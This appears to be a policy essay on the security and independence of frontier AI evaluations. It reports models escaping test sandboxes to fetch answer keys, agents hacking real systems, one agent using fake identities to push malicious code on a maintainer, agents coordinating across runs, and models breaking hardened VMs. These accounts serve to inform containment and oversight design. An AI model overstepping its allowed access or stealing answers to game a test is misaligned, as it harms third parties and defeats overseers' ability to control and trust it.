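On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. The models were taking a hacking test run by OpenAI itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies the test as CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities. According to *AI Models Escaped Safety Testing in July 2026*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, the models were trying to get test solutions from a Hugging Face database.

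Testing at the developer keeps the weights on the developer's own servers, but it did not protect Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI had meant to seal the sandbox, and it had skilled staff, plenty of money and full access to its own models. Its failure suggests that knowing a model well is not enough to contain it.

The incident also suggests that a national centre would need to protect its test material from the models it tests, as well as from spies and criminals. A model trying to get a high score has a reason to steal the answers, and the more answer keys a central store holds, the more models could raise their scores by breaking into it.

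Hugging Face is a poor stand-in for a national vault, though, because it is a commercial service on the internet, whereas the Federation of American Scientists proposes a core with no outside connection. The more practical lesson is to keep answer keys off the machines where models take tests. A tester can often save the model's answers, shut the model down and then bring in the key. This doesn't work for every hacking test, because the flag has to be somewhere the model can find it, but the tester can still keep the written solution elsewhere.

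### Failures at outside testers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own hacking tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The two that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed.

All six runs involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, the private tester with the misconfigured sandbox. In its instructions, Anthropic described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open without either of them knowing. Claude therefore assumed, at least at first, that the real systems it found were part of the exercise.

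Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't a good estimate of how often a model will misbehave. Many of the other runs may never have given Claude an open connection or a reason to use one.

The three models also reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then dismissed the possibility. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic is rightly cautious about inferring a trend from three incidents, and a tester couldn't have relied on any of these models to stop in time.

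The first review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious as those four.

The same partner had built the evaluations in all four incidents. This roughly matches the last row of the table, where one faulty set-up can affect every test that depends on it. Anthropic could have had the same problem with ten evaluators if all ten had rented that environment.

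Splitting the work between companies may also have made the mistake harder to catch. Anthropic says either company could have checked the connections before testing or watched the runs more closely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A single organisation can make the same mistake, but it can't assume another organisation has checked.

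### The British institute's own incident

The UK's national institute, AISI, didn't do clearly better. Its *Incident Report* covers a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts at a challenge. In ten of those attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

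According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, which was then its standard practice for hacking tests, so the models hadn't escaped. The institute had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and says it was too slow to reconsider.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on an alert person.

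Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are unreliable because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Testers normally treat repeated runs as independent samples, but that assumption fails if models can leave things for each other on the open internet.

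Within about seven months, a developer, a private tester and a national institute had all lost control of a model during a test. These incidents don't show that any of the three is the safest place for testing. UK AISI noticed its problem much sooner than Irregular and Anthropic noticed theirs. The misbehaviour began on July 25, the institute's security team spotted unusual data leaving the system on July 28, and staff had contained it about an hour after discovering the cause. The Irregular incidents went unnoticed for about three months in the earliest case in the first review and about seven months in the January case.

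That comparison probably has more to do with monitoring than with who owned the site. UK AISI's general security systems monitored the network, although it had no monitor built to follow the evaluation itself. Anthropic mostly had automated tools review a sample of records after the runs finished.

Poorly built tasks contributed to the incidents at both outside testers. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In two of the Irregular incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target and looked for another. Testers can therefore improve security by checking that every task has a legitimate solution. Checked tasks are also easy to share, which favours common tools. But faulty tasks don't fully explain the incidents, since UK AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the model had everything it needed.

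### Taking the tests offline

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude, including some on federal, state and local government websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it shouldn't have, and bypassed restrictions to reach public data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a homicide tip that began, "I may have information regarding this case."

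Anthropic considered these actions less serious than the earlier break-ins. They still matter for the choice of test site, because a model can fill in a police form without great hacking skill, and a rule that covered only the most dangerous hacking tests could easily miss such a case. The actions also happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal use, so the company couldn't attribute the problem to an outside partner.

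*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, explains that the company similarly strengthened its containment with offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines. An offline rule therefore works only if the barrier enforcing it holds, so testers have to keep checking that barrier with newer models.

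UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By the start of October, AISI could resume most of its testing.

Anthropic has also written rules for outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. Anthropic asks them to do the following:

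- Run hacking tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model itself.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test, under close human supervision.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" is better than a claim that no internet exists, because the claim may turn out to be false.
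- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop the run if it leaves the agreed scope.

Many testers share these rules, much as supporters of federated testing want, but a developer wrote them. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models while it prepared the rules. The pause was sensible after what had happened, but it also shows that a developer can stop independent testing for security reasons. A less scrupulous company could give the same reason to keep out an unwelcome tester. Rules written by a government or a standards body would make that harder.

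The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to use short-lived credentials, limit the agent's permissions and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards, which seems right, given that Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target.

Offline tests are less realistic. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so a model without internet access may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. Testers can copy useful tools into the sandbox or, as UK AISI is doing, control which connections a model may make. They can also build an imitation of the internet, but a crude one might make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested. For most tests, this loss of realism is probably acceptable. But if a result falls just below a danger threshold, the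 tester should report that the model was tested offline.

### How a secret test can meet a secret model

Even with a sealed sandbox, the tester and developer still have to decide whose computers to use. The developer shouldn't see the tester's questions or have its model weights taken by the tester. There are five main ways to bring the questions and weights together.

| Method | What the tester has to trust | What the developer has to trust |
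|---|---|---|
| Remote access to the model | The developer won't keep the questions, and it is supplying the right model | The tester won't misuse the model or let anyone else use it |
| Sending the test to the developer | The developer will run the test properly, report the true result and not train on the questions | The test software is safe to run |
| Sending the weights to a government site | The weights belong to the model that the public will get | The site can keep thieves out, and the government won't use the model for other purposes |
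| Evaluators on the developer's premises | The developer is showing them its real systems and won't copy their test | The evaluators won't pass on trade secrets |
| A secure enclave | The chip's maker, and software that the tester has checked | The chip's maker, and software that the developer has checked |

Remote access is the cheapest method for most outsiders, because the developer supplies the computers and keeps the weights. The tester can also keep the answer key and send only the questions. But a tester who asks the developer not to log the questions, as UK AISI does, can't easily check whether the developer complies.

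Remote access also makes a complete air gap impossible, because a sandbox at the tester's site needs at least one connection to a model at the developer's. Anthropic's rules allow exactly one, which is much safer than open internet access, but people still have to secure both ends.

If the tester sends the whole test to the developer, the developer reveals only the result. This protects the model the most and the test the least. It makes sense for questions that the tester is willing to use only once, and for early checks on a model that the developer won't let outsiders use. The tester could ask for full records of the run, but a dishonest developer could rerun the test and send only the best attempt.

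Sending the weights to a government site hides the questions from the developer but puts the weights at risk. The site can cut every outside connection, which especially helps with tests that use classified material. But it needs enough chips to run the model, and any special software the developer uses. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights so the government could later check that the released model is the one it tested. For a closed model, somebody would still have to check the copy on the developer's servers.

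Evaluators who work on the developer's premises, as in the embedded assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic, avoid moving the weights and can notice things that remote testers can't. The main expense is staff. Evaluators with secret test questions also have to run them on machines the developer controls.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It could let a tester and a developer work together without either one handing over its secrets:

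1. The two sides agree on a program to run the test, and each inspects the code.
2. The program starts inside the enclave. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected. This check is called remote attestation.
4. If they match, the developer sends the model and the tester sends the questions, both in encrypted form. Only the program inside the enclave can decrypt them.
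5. The program runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed to release, such as a score.

Neither side has to trust the other's promises about logging or copying. If someone secretly added code to save the questions, the program's fingerprint would change, and the tester could refuse to send them.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this approach with UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used a small public model and harmless test data, so it shows that the steps can work together, but not that a developer would trust an enclave with its best model or that a government would trust one with a weapons test.

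*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes another prototype, which ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 models inside enclaves. The design also lets users check later that the model answering their questions is one that passed the audit. Otherwise, a developer could test one version and sell another. But Llama's weights were already public, so again a leak would have done little harm.

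Enclaves probably cost more in engineering than in computing. Both sides need experts to inspect the program after every change as well as at the start. A frontier model may also need many chips, and the enclave must then protect the connections between them as well as the chips themselves. A shared, well-checked program would let many testers split the engineering cost, but one flaw in it could expose all of their tests.

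Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial enclaves, especially when they could physically handle the machine, as the company hosting an enclave can every day. A tester might therefore be uneasy about an enclave in the developer's own building, and the developer about one in a government laboratory. A host that both sides trust would help, but finding one brings back some of the difficulty the enclave was meant to remove.

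### What an enclave can't hide safely

A more basic problem is deciding what the enclave should release. If it releases only a score, the test and the model are both fairly safe, but nobody can read the model's answers, so a serious mistake could go unnoticed. In the 2024 exercise, Singapore's first score for Llama was more than six points too low, and the teams found out why by going through the answers together. Testers also need full records to notice cheating.

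If the enclave releases the full record instead, the tester can check the result, but the developer may learn the questions from it. The record may also contain hazardous answers. As a compromise, the enclave could release a small random sample of answers to a few cleared people from each side. This would probably catch common scoring errors but miss rare ones.

Elicitation is difficult for the same reason. Testers improve their prompts by reading what went wrong and trying again, and they may do this hundreds of times, letting a little more information out of the enclave each time. It would be easier to do this work on harmless practice questions outside the enclave and save the secret questions for the final run. UK AISI already tunes its methods on one set of tasks and tests on another, so this might not be a big change.

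Hacking tests are harder still, because a dangerous agent needs both an enclave to keep people from looking in and a sandbox to keep the model from getting out. Since the summer of 2026, testers have also wanted live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, but a human monitor can't watch activity that the enclave hides. An automated monitor could run inside the enclave, stop the test if something looks wrong, and send out a simple alarm, but both sides would have to trust it too. For now, enclaves seem much better suited to question-and-answer tests than to tests of agents that attack networks.

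Researchers broadly agree that outsiders need deeper access to models and that secure infrastructure can provide it with little loss of security. Much of the remaining work is practical. Somebody has to decide which tests need which kind of access, then pay engineers to build systems fast enough to use before a release.

### When the model travels instead

Medicine has more experience with testing at many sites. MedPerf, a platform from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, tests medical models on hospitals' data without collecting the data in one place. The participants first agree on the task and the scoring method. The platform then sends each model to the hospitals, which run it on their own patients' records and return only the results. In a brain tumour challenge, MedPerf helped organisers test dozens of models at about 30 institutions on several continents.

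This is one of the best working examples of federated testing. The hospitals keep control of their data, and the model is tested on different patients and scanners at each one, so a good result at one hospital can't hide a bad result at another. But each hospital has to do a lot of work to prepare its data in the same format, and a mistake in that work can look like a fault in the model.

The method works partly because the patient data is usually more sensitive than the model. A hospital that copied a tumour-detecting model could cheat the model's owner, but it couldn't use the copy to attack a power grid. Sending a frontier model to other sites is much riskier. If 30 sites held its weights and each had an independent 2% chance of a breach per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 45%.

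Frontier testers could copy MedPerf's common rules but move the tests rather than the model. The model would stay at one well-guarded site, and 30 testers would each send their own secret questions to an enclave there. One breach might still expose the model, but adding testers wouldn't require more copies of the weights. If the enclave also deleted each test after running it, a thief who broke in later would find few of the questions.

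## Who can publish an unwelcome result?

Good security keeps test results from thieves, but a company or government may also want to keep them from the public. A tester is independent if it can investigate and report without permission from anyone the result might embarrass. That takes four freedoms:

- choosing the target, including models that a company uses only internally
- choosing the method, including the computing budget and the depth of access
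- publishing the result, in the tester's own words and in time to matter
- keeping access afterwards, so that one bad report doesn't end the tester's work

The last freedom affects the other three. If a developer revokes an evaluator's access after a critical report, other evaluators may write more cautiously.

| Freedom | Developer's own team | Third-party evaluator | Government centre |
|---|---|---|---|
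| Choose the target | Can reach every model, but managers set the priorities | Can test open models and public services, but needs an invitation for anything else | Much the same as a third party, unless a law gives it more |
| Choose the method | Has the widest choice, within its budget and deadlines | Has to work with the access and time the developer allows | Has to work with the access it gets, though it can add classified knowledge |
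| Publish | Needs the company's approval | Depends on its contract | Depends on its government |
| Keep access | The team keeps its access, but a critic could lose their job | The developer can end it | The developer can end it, but may not want to offend a government |

An outsider who tests a released model through an ordinary account comes closest to having all four freedoms, but has to ask the developer for anything deeper than black-box access. So when testing is voluntary, testers with more access tend to depend more on the developer's permission.

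### Staying on good terms

"Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." He thinks short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all follow from this.

A developer can weaken a test without forbidding anything. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Testers also often share one connection to the model, which has a usage cap. A team that reaches the cap halfway through has to drop some runs or give the model fewer tokens, which can make the model look less capable than it is.

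An evaluator that wants to be invited back can, without lying, choose a less awkward risk to study or write that a model "showed some ability" when "completed the attack" would be equally accurate. Readers would find either choice very hard to detect.

There is little public evidence of how often companies withdraw access from evaluators who criticise them. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and then got more access, the opposite of what Chan's argument would lead us to expect. But Anthropic chose to give that access, and a company that punished its critics might leave no evidence, because an evaluator who isn't invited back can rarely prove why.

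Other critics object to the evaluators' social ties. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out individuals at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe.

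One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing its models.

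These complaints are about opposite mistakes. An evaluator who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends at OpenAI might play it down. Neither kind of tie shows that a particular finding is wrong. METR's answer about timing seems adequate for the finished investigation, but the family tie could matter in future work at OpenAI. METR could fairly easily avoid that problem by assigning the work to someone else.

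Replacing these groups with ordinary businesses would introduce a different conflict of interest. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, already evaluates AI systems, and a firm like that has an interest in keeping its clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, but these developers compete fiercely. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about the field's independence, just as Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outside evaluators more work.

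### Trouble at the American centre

A government centre doesn't need a developer's money, but it does need the support of politicians. The American centre, CAISSI, had a difficult 2026.

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. A department official said only that it had decided to go in another direction. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary that August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Burns was ousted after four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

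Chris Fall was director of CAISI for three months. The department confirmed to Axios on July 20 that he was resigning, although Khanna cites reports that the White House had forced him out too. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, replaced him as acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

Meanwhile, the centre was publishing less. DIGITIMES Asia's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* cites a June Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* says the Commerce Department also took down its page about the testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

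Politicians from both parties objected. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that the centre's published work had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also pointed out that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA decide when to share its hacking assessments with developers and researchers.

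The centre still published its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July. But Khanna cites reports that its latest evaluations of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, even though the administration had directed it in the AI Action Plan to study both. The joint assessment is little evidence of whether the centre could publish bad news about an American company, because it concerned a Chinese model with public weights and UK AISI could presumably have published it alone.

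The centre's staff may also have lost some written protection. On August 19, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the new version dropped independent review of scientific methods and commitments to protect data from suppression, delay and alteration. Senator Wyden's office (2026) lists NIST among the bodies whose work the change puts at risk. Both letters are mainly about census and economic data, but the policy presumably covers CAISSI as well. If so, scientists there have one less rule to appeal to when a manager holds back a report.

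In October, the White House moved closer to running the centre itself. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office had reportedly made the September request to hold new models back from UK AISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News.

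Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Other people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move.

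Both could be right. Officials who work beside the president's advisers may be better able to get a dangerous release delayed, and a private warning that works is more useful than a public report that everyone ignores. But the public could not tell whether the centre had given such a warning or whether anyone had overruled it. As of November 8, the centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research, so the loss of public independence is much better documented than any gain in influence.

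UK AISI has kept more of its freedom to publish. It released a detailed account of its own failures in the July hacking exercise, which must have been embarrassing. But the White House's request in September, while it lasted, denied the institute early access to at least one model, so the institute couldn't choose what to test, even though it could still publish what it liked. It is also part of a British government department, so a future minister might be able to stop it from publishing.

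### The auditors of Gujarat

Illinois will soon let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence about how that arrangement can go wrong and how to improve it.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards were good. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

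Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
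2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random 20% of the sites, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the measurements. The paper calls these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

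The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, paying them about 24,000 rupees on average. In most cases a proper audit cost more than that, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the backcheckers to a sample of these plants.

The old system was largely corrupt. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit, while the backcheckers found that 59% were. Auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, where only 19% of the backcheckers' readings fell. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

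The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come just from using more honest firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and it was clear for water pollution but not for air. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. The average is also sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

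The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The changes also seem to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the backchecks. And auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody checked their work.

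### How far the result carries over to AI

The result supports taking the choice and payment of auditors away from developers, as the clearinghouse proposal would. It also suggests that accreditation and rotation are not enough, since Gujarat had both while its auditors were falsifying more than a quarter of their readings.

But AI evaluators depend on developers more for access than for money. METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, but it still needs their permission to access their systems. A central fund wouldn't change that, so an AI version of the experiment would also have to require developers to accept whichever evaluator they were assigned and to give every evaluator the same depth of access.

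Backchecks would also be harder for AI evaluations. A backchecker in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and expect a similar reading. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team would need the exact version of the model, which the developer would have to save, along with the first team's prompts, budget and scoring tools. Even then, small differences between the results would not prove that the first team had misreported. The second team could catch invented results, but it would repeat any weakness in the original test.

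A 20% chance of a backcheck also deters less when each auditor does only a few audits. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who does ten audits a year has about an 89% chance of at least one backcheck, while an auditor who does two has a 36% chance. Because there are few frontier developers, backcheckers would probably have to check most of the audits.

Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms did this work in the two regions. Far fewer organisations could assess a frontier developer, and they have different specialities, so a random draw might send an expert on scheming to test chemistry knowledge. Drawing at random from the evaluators qualified for each risk would be better. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business, as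 an AI evaluator would.

The effect on pollution is less likely to carry over than the effect on honesty. Gujarat's regulator had power over the plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the study plants that later filed reports. An American AI developer that receives an honest report of terrible results faces no comparable routine penalty, so it might publish the report and carry on as before.

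### When Boeing's staff acted for the regulator

Another way to test a complicated product is to let the maker's own experts do the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long done this because it can't employ enough specialists to check every part of every design. Some people who support letting AI developers test their own systems make a similar argument.

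The FAA used to appoint individual company engineers to act for it, and they dealt with the agency directly. In 2009, it gave Boeing a broader authorisation to select and manage these employees itself, while the agency supervised the system as a whole. The employees could approve designs and test results on the government's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The House transportation committee published its final report on the aircraft's certification in September 2020.

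The committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

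Boeing knew enough to see the danger, but the information didn't reach the regulator because the people who were supposed to pass it on worked for Boeing. An AI developer's safety team could be in the same position if it has an alarming result and a manager who wants to launch.

Delegation was not the only cause of the crashes, though, and American airlines had an excellent safety record while the FAA delegated heavily. Government employees didn't always do better. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on safety questions after Boeing objected.

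Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in a December 2020 law, which requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and forbids managers to interfere with their work for the agency. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff could copy both rules. It could also require those staff to send it any test result above a set danger level directly, without needing a manager's approval.

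### One tester or many?

A tester's independence seems to depend more on who pays it, appoints it and grants it access than on how many testers there are. Gujarat had dozens of competing audit firms, and the competition probably made their audits less honest, because a plant could look for the most lenient firm. The same firms became far more honest when plants could no longer choose or pay them. A single tester isn't reliably independent either, as the FAA's managers showed. CAISI and UK AISI are both national centres, but only one has stopped publishing.

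The number of separate authorities that control publication still matters, because a single authority could silence every tester. Suppose three testers find the same problem, and each has a 50% chance of being allowed to publish it. If three unrelated authorities decide, the chance that at least one report comes out is about 88%. If all three testers need permission from the same company, the chance is only 50%. A national centre, a foreign institute and an evaluator with a legal right of access would together be much safer than three evaluators on voluntary contracts with one developer.

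A national centre could be more independent if its director had a fixed term and it had to publish at least a summary of every evaluation by a set date. The equivalent for third-party evaluators would be a right to publish with only narrow redactions and a right to evaluate the next model.

The centre can't put classified results on its website, so they need another outlet. The law could require the centre to send them to a bipartisan congressional committee within a fixed time. Hawley's bill comes close to this by requiring reports to Congress.

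## Cost, speed and the record of military test ranges

A good test suite costs about as much to build for one developer as for ten. Suppose ten developers each spend $2 million (an invented figure) on their own suite for the same risk, for a total of $20 million. If they shared one suite, they would spend $2 million in total, or $200,000 each.

Sharing saves a smaller percentage of the total cost, because someone still has to run the tests on every model. If each developer needs four evaluations a year, and each evaluation costs $300,000 in staff and computing, the running costs come to $12 million with or without a shared suite. Sharing then cuts the first year's total from $32 million to $14 million, a saving of 56% rather than 90%. The percentage saved falls as each test uses more computing.

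Developers can also share a suite without a national centre, since they can already download the tests in UK AISI's open collection and run them at their own sites. A centre would save the most on tests that are too secret to share, such as those for weapons knowledge. Some of the extra $18 million would be well spent, because ten teams would build ten different tests and probably notice different problems.

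### Waiting in line

A centre that tests everyone's models makes developers wait for one another. The simplest mathematical model of a queue, called M/M/1, assumes that the centre does one evaluation at a time in order of arrival, that requests arrive at random, and that the length of an evaluation also varies at random. The average time in months from request to result, including the test itself, is then:

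1 ÷ (evaluations the centre can finish per month − requests per month)

If the centre can finish four evaluations a month and three requests arrive, the average wait is 1 ÷ (4 − 3), or one month. If 3.6 requests arrive, it is 1 ÷ (4 − 3.6), or two and a half months. A 20% rise in requests makes the average wait two and a half times as long, even though the centre is still idle a tenth of the time.

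| Requests per month | Share of time the centre is busy | Average time to a result | Chance that a result takes over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Half a month | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 1 month | 37% |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 months | 67% |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 months | 90% |

In this model, a centre that received three requests a month would miss the 30-day access window in Executive Order 14409 more than a third of the time. The developer could wait to hand over its AI system until the centre was free. This would leave the full 30 days for testing but delay the release.

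The model probably overstates how much evaluations vary in length. If each one took exactly a quarter of a month, the average time would fall to about 0.6 months with three requests a month and 1.4 months with 3.6. But requests may cluster more than the model assumes, because competing developers may want tests in the same fortnight, and that would make the queue longer.

If the centre receives three requests a month, it would need enough capacity for six to finish 95% of evaluations within a month. Its staff and computers would then be idle half the time. That idle time is reasonable because it makes evaluations faster, but a budget office might well treat it as waste.

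Dividing the same capacity among separate testers would lengthen the delays. If four testers could each finish one evaluation a month, and each got a quarter of the three monthly requests, an evaluation would take four months on average, including the wait. If they shared one queue and sent each model to the first free tester, it would take about a month and a half. Federated testers could therefore get much of a centre's speed, as long as developers and governments accepted a result from any of them. A developer that tests its own model doesn't have to join a queue, which is one of the better arguments for letting it do the routine work.

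### What testers pay now

Outside testers who get only three days with a model can't complete an evaluation that takes a week, even if the queue is short. The usage cap on their shared connection also creates a second queue, because one tester's heavy use can leave less for the others.

Computing costs are rising too. Axios reports that some hacking benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build because bigger tests use so much computing. In the joint exercise of July 2025, ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, used at most a billion tokens. With the 100 million tokens per attempt that UK AISI allowed in its 2026 experiments, the same test could use 40 billion. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, the cost of testing one model would rise from $5,000 to $200,000, excluding the cost of analysing the results. A shared centre would have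 to pay this for every model it tested, whereas it could spread the cost of building a test suite across many models.

Test material can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that a client wanted a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, on the market where hackers sell them. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

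At those prices, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million for the flaws alone. A flaw also loses most of its value as a test once the software's maker has fixed it and published the details. Sharing the cost makes sense, but testers shouldn't copy the flaws to ten sites, because a leaked zero-day can be used in real attacks. One AI company suggested a cheaper approach for Canal, letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet. That seems unwise given what models did on the open internet that summer.

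The American centre, CAISSI, couldn't buy many of these benchmarks. ABC News reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. If CAISSI spent its whole budget on zero-days, it could buy between 100 and 200. Comparisons between national budgets are rough, because agencies such as the NSA also contribute people and knowledge to American testing. But a centre with $10 million could hardly keep half of its capacity free for busy months.

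### The military's shared ranges

The American military has dealt with the same tradeoff for decades. It tests weapons at shared ranges and laboratories because few weapons programmes could afford their own wind tunnel or missile range. The Air Force set up its test centre in 1951 to bring testing under one organisation, make methods consistent and reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft accidents, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). Supporters of a national AI centre similarly argue that it would make testing more consistent.

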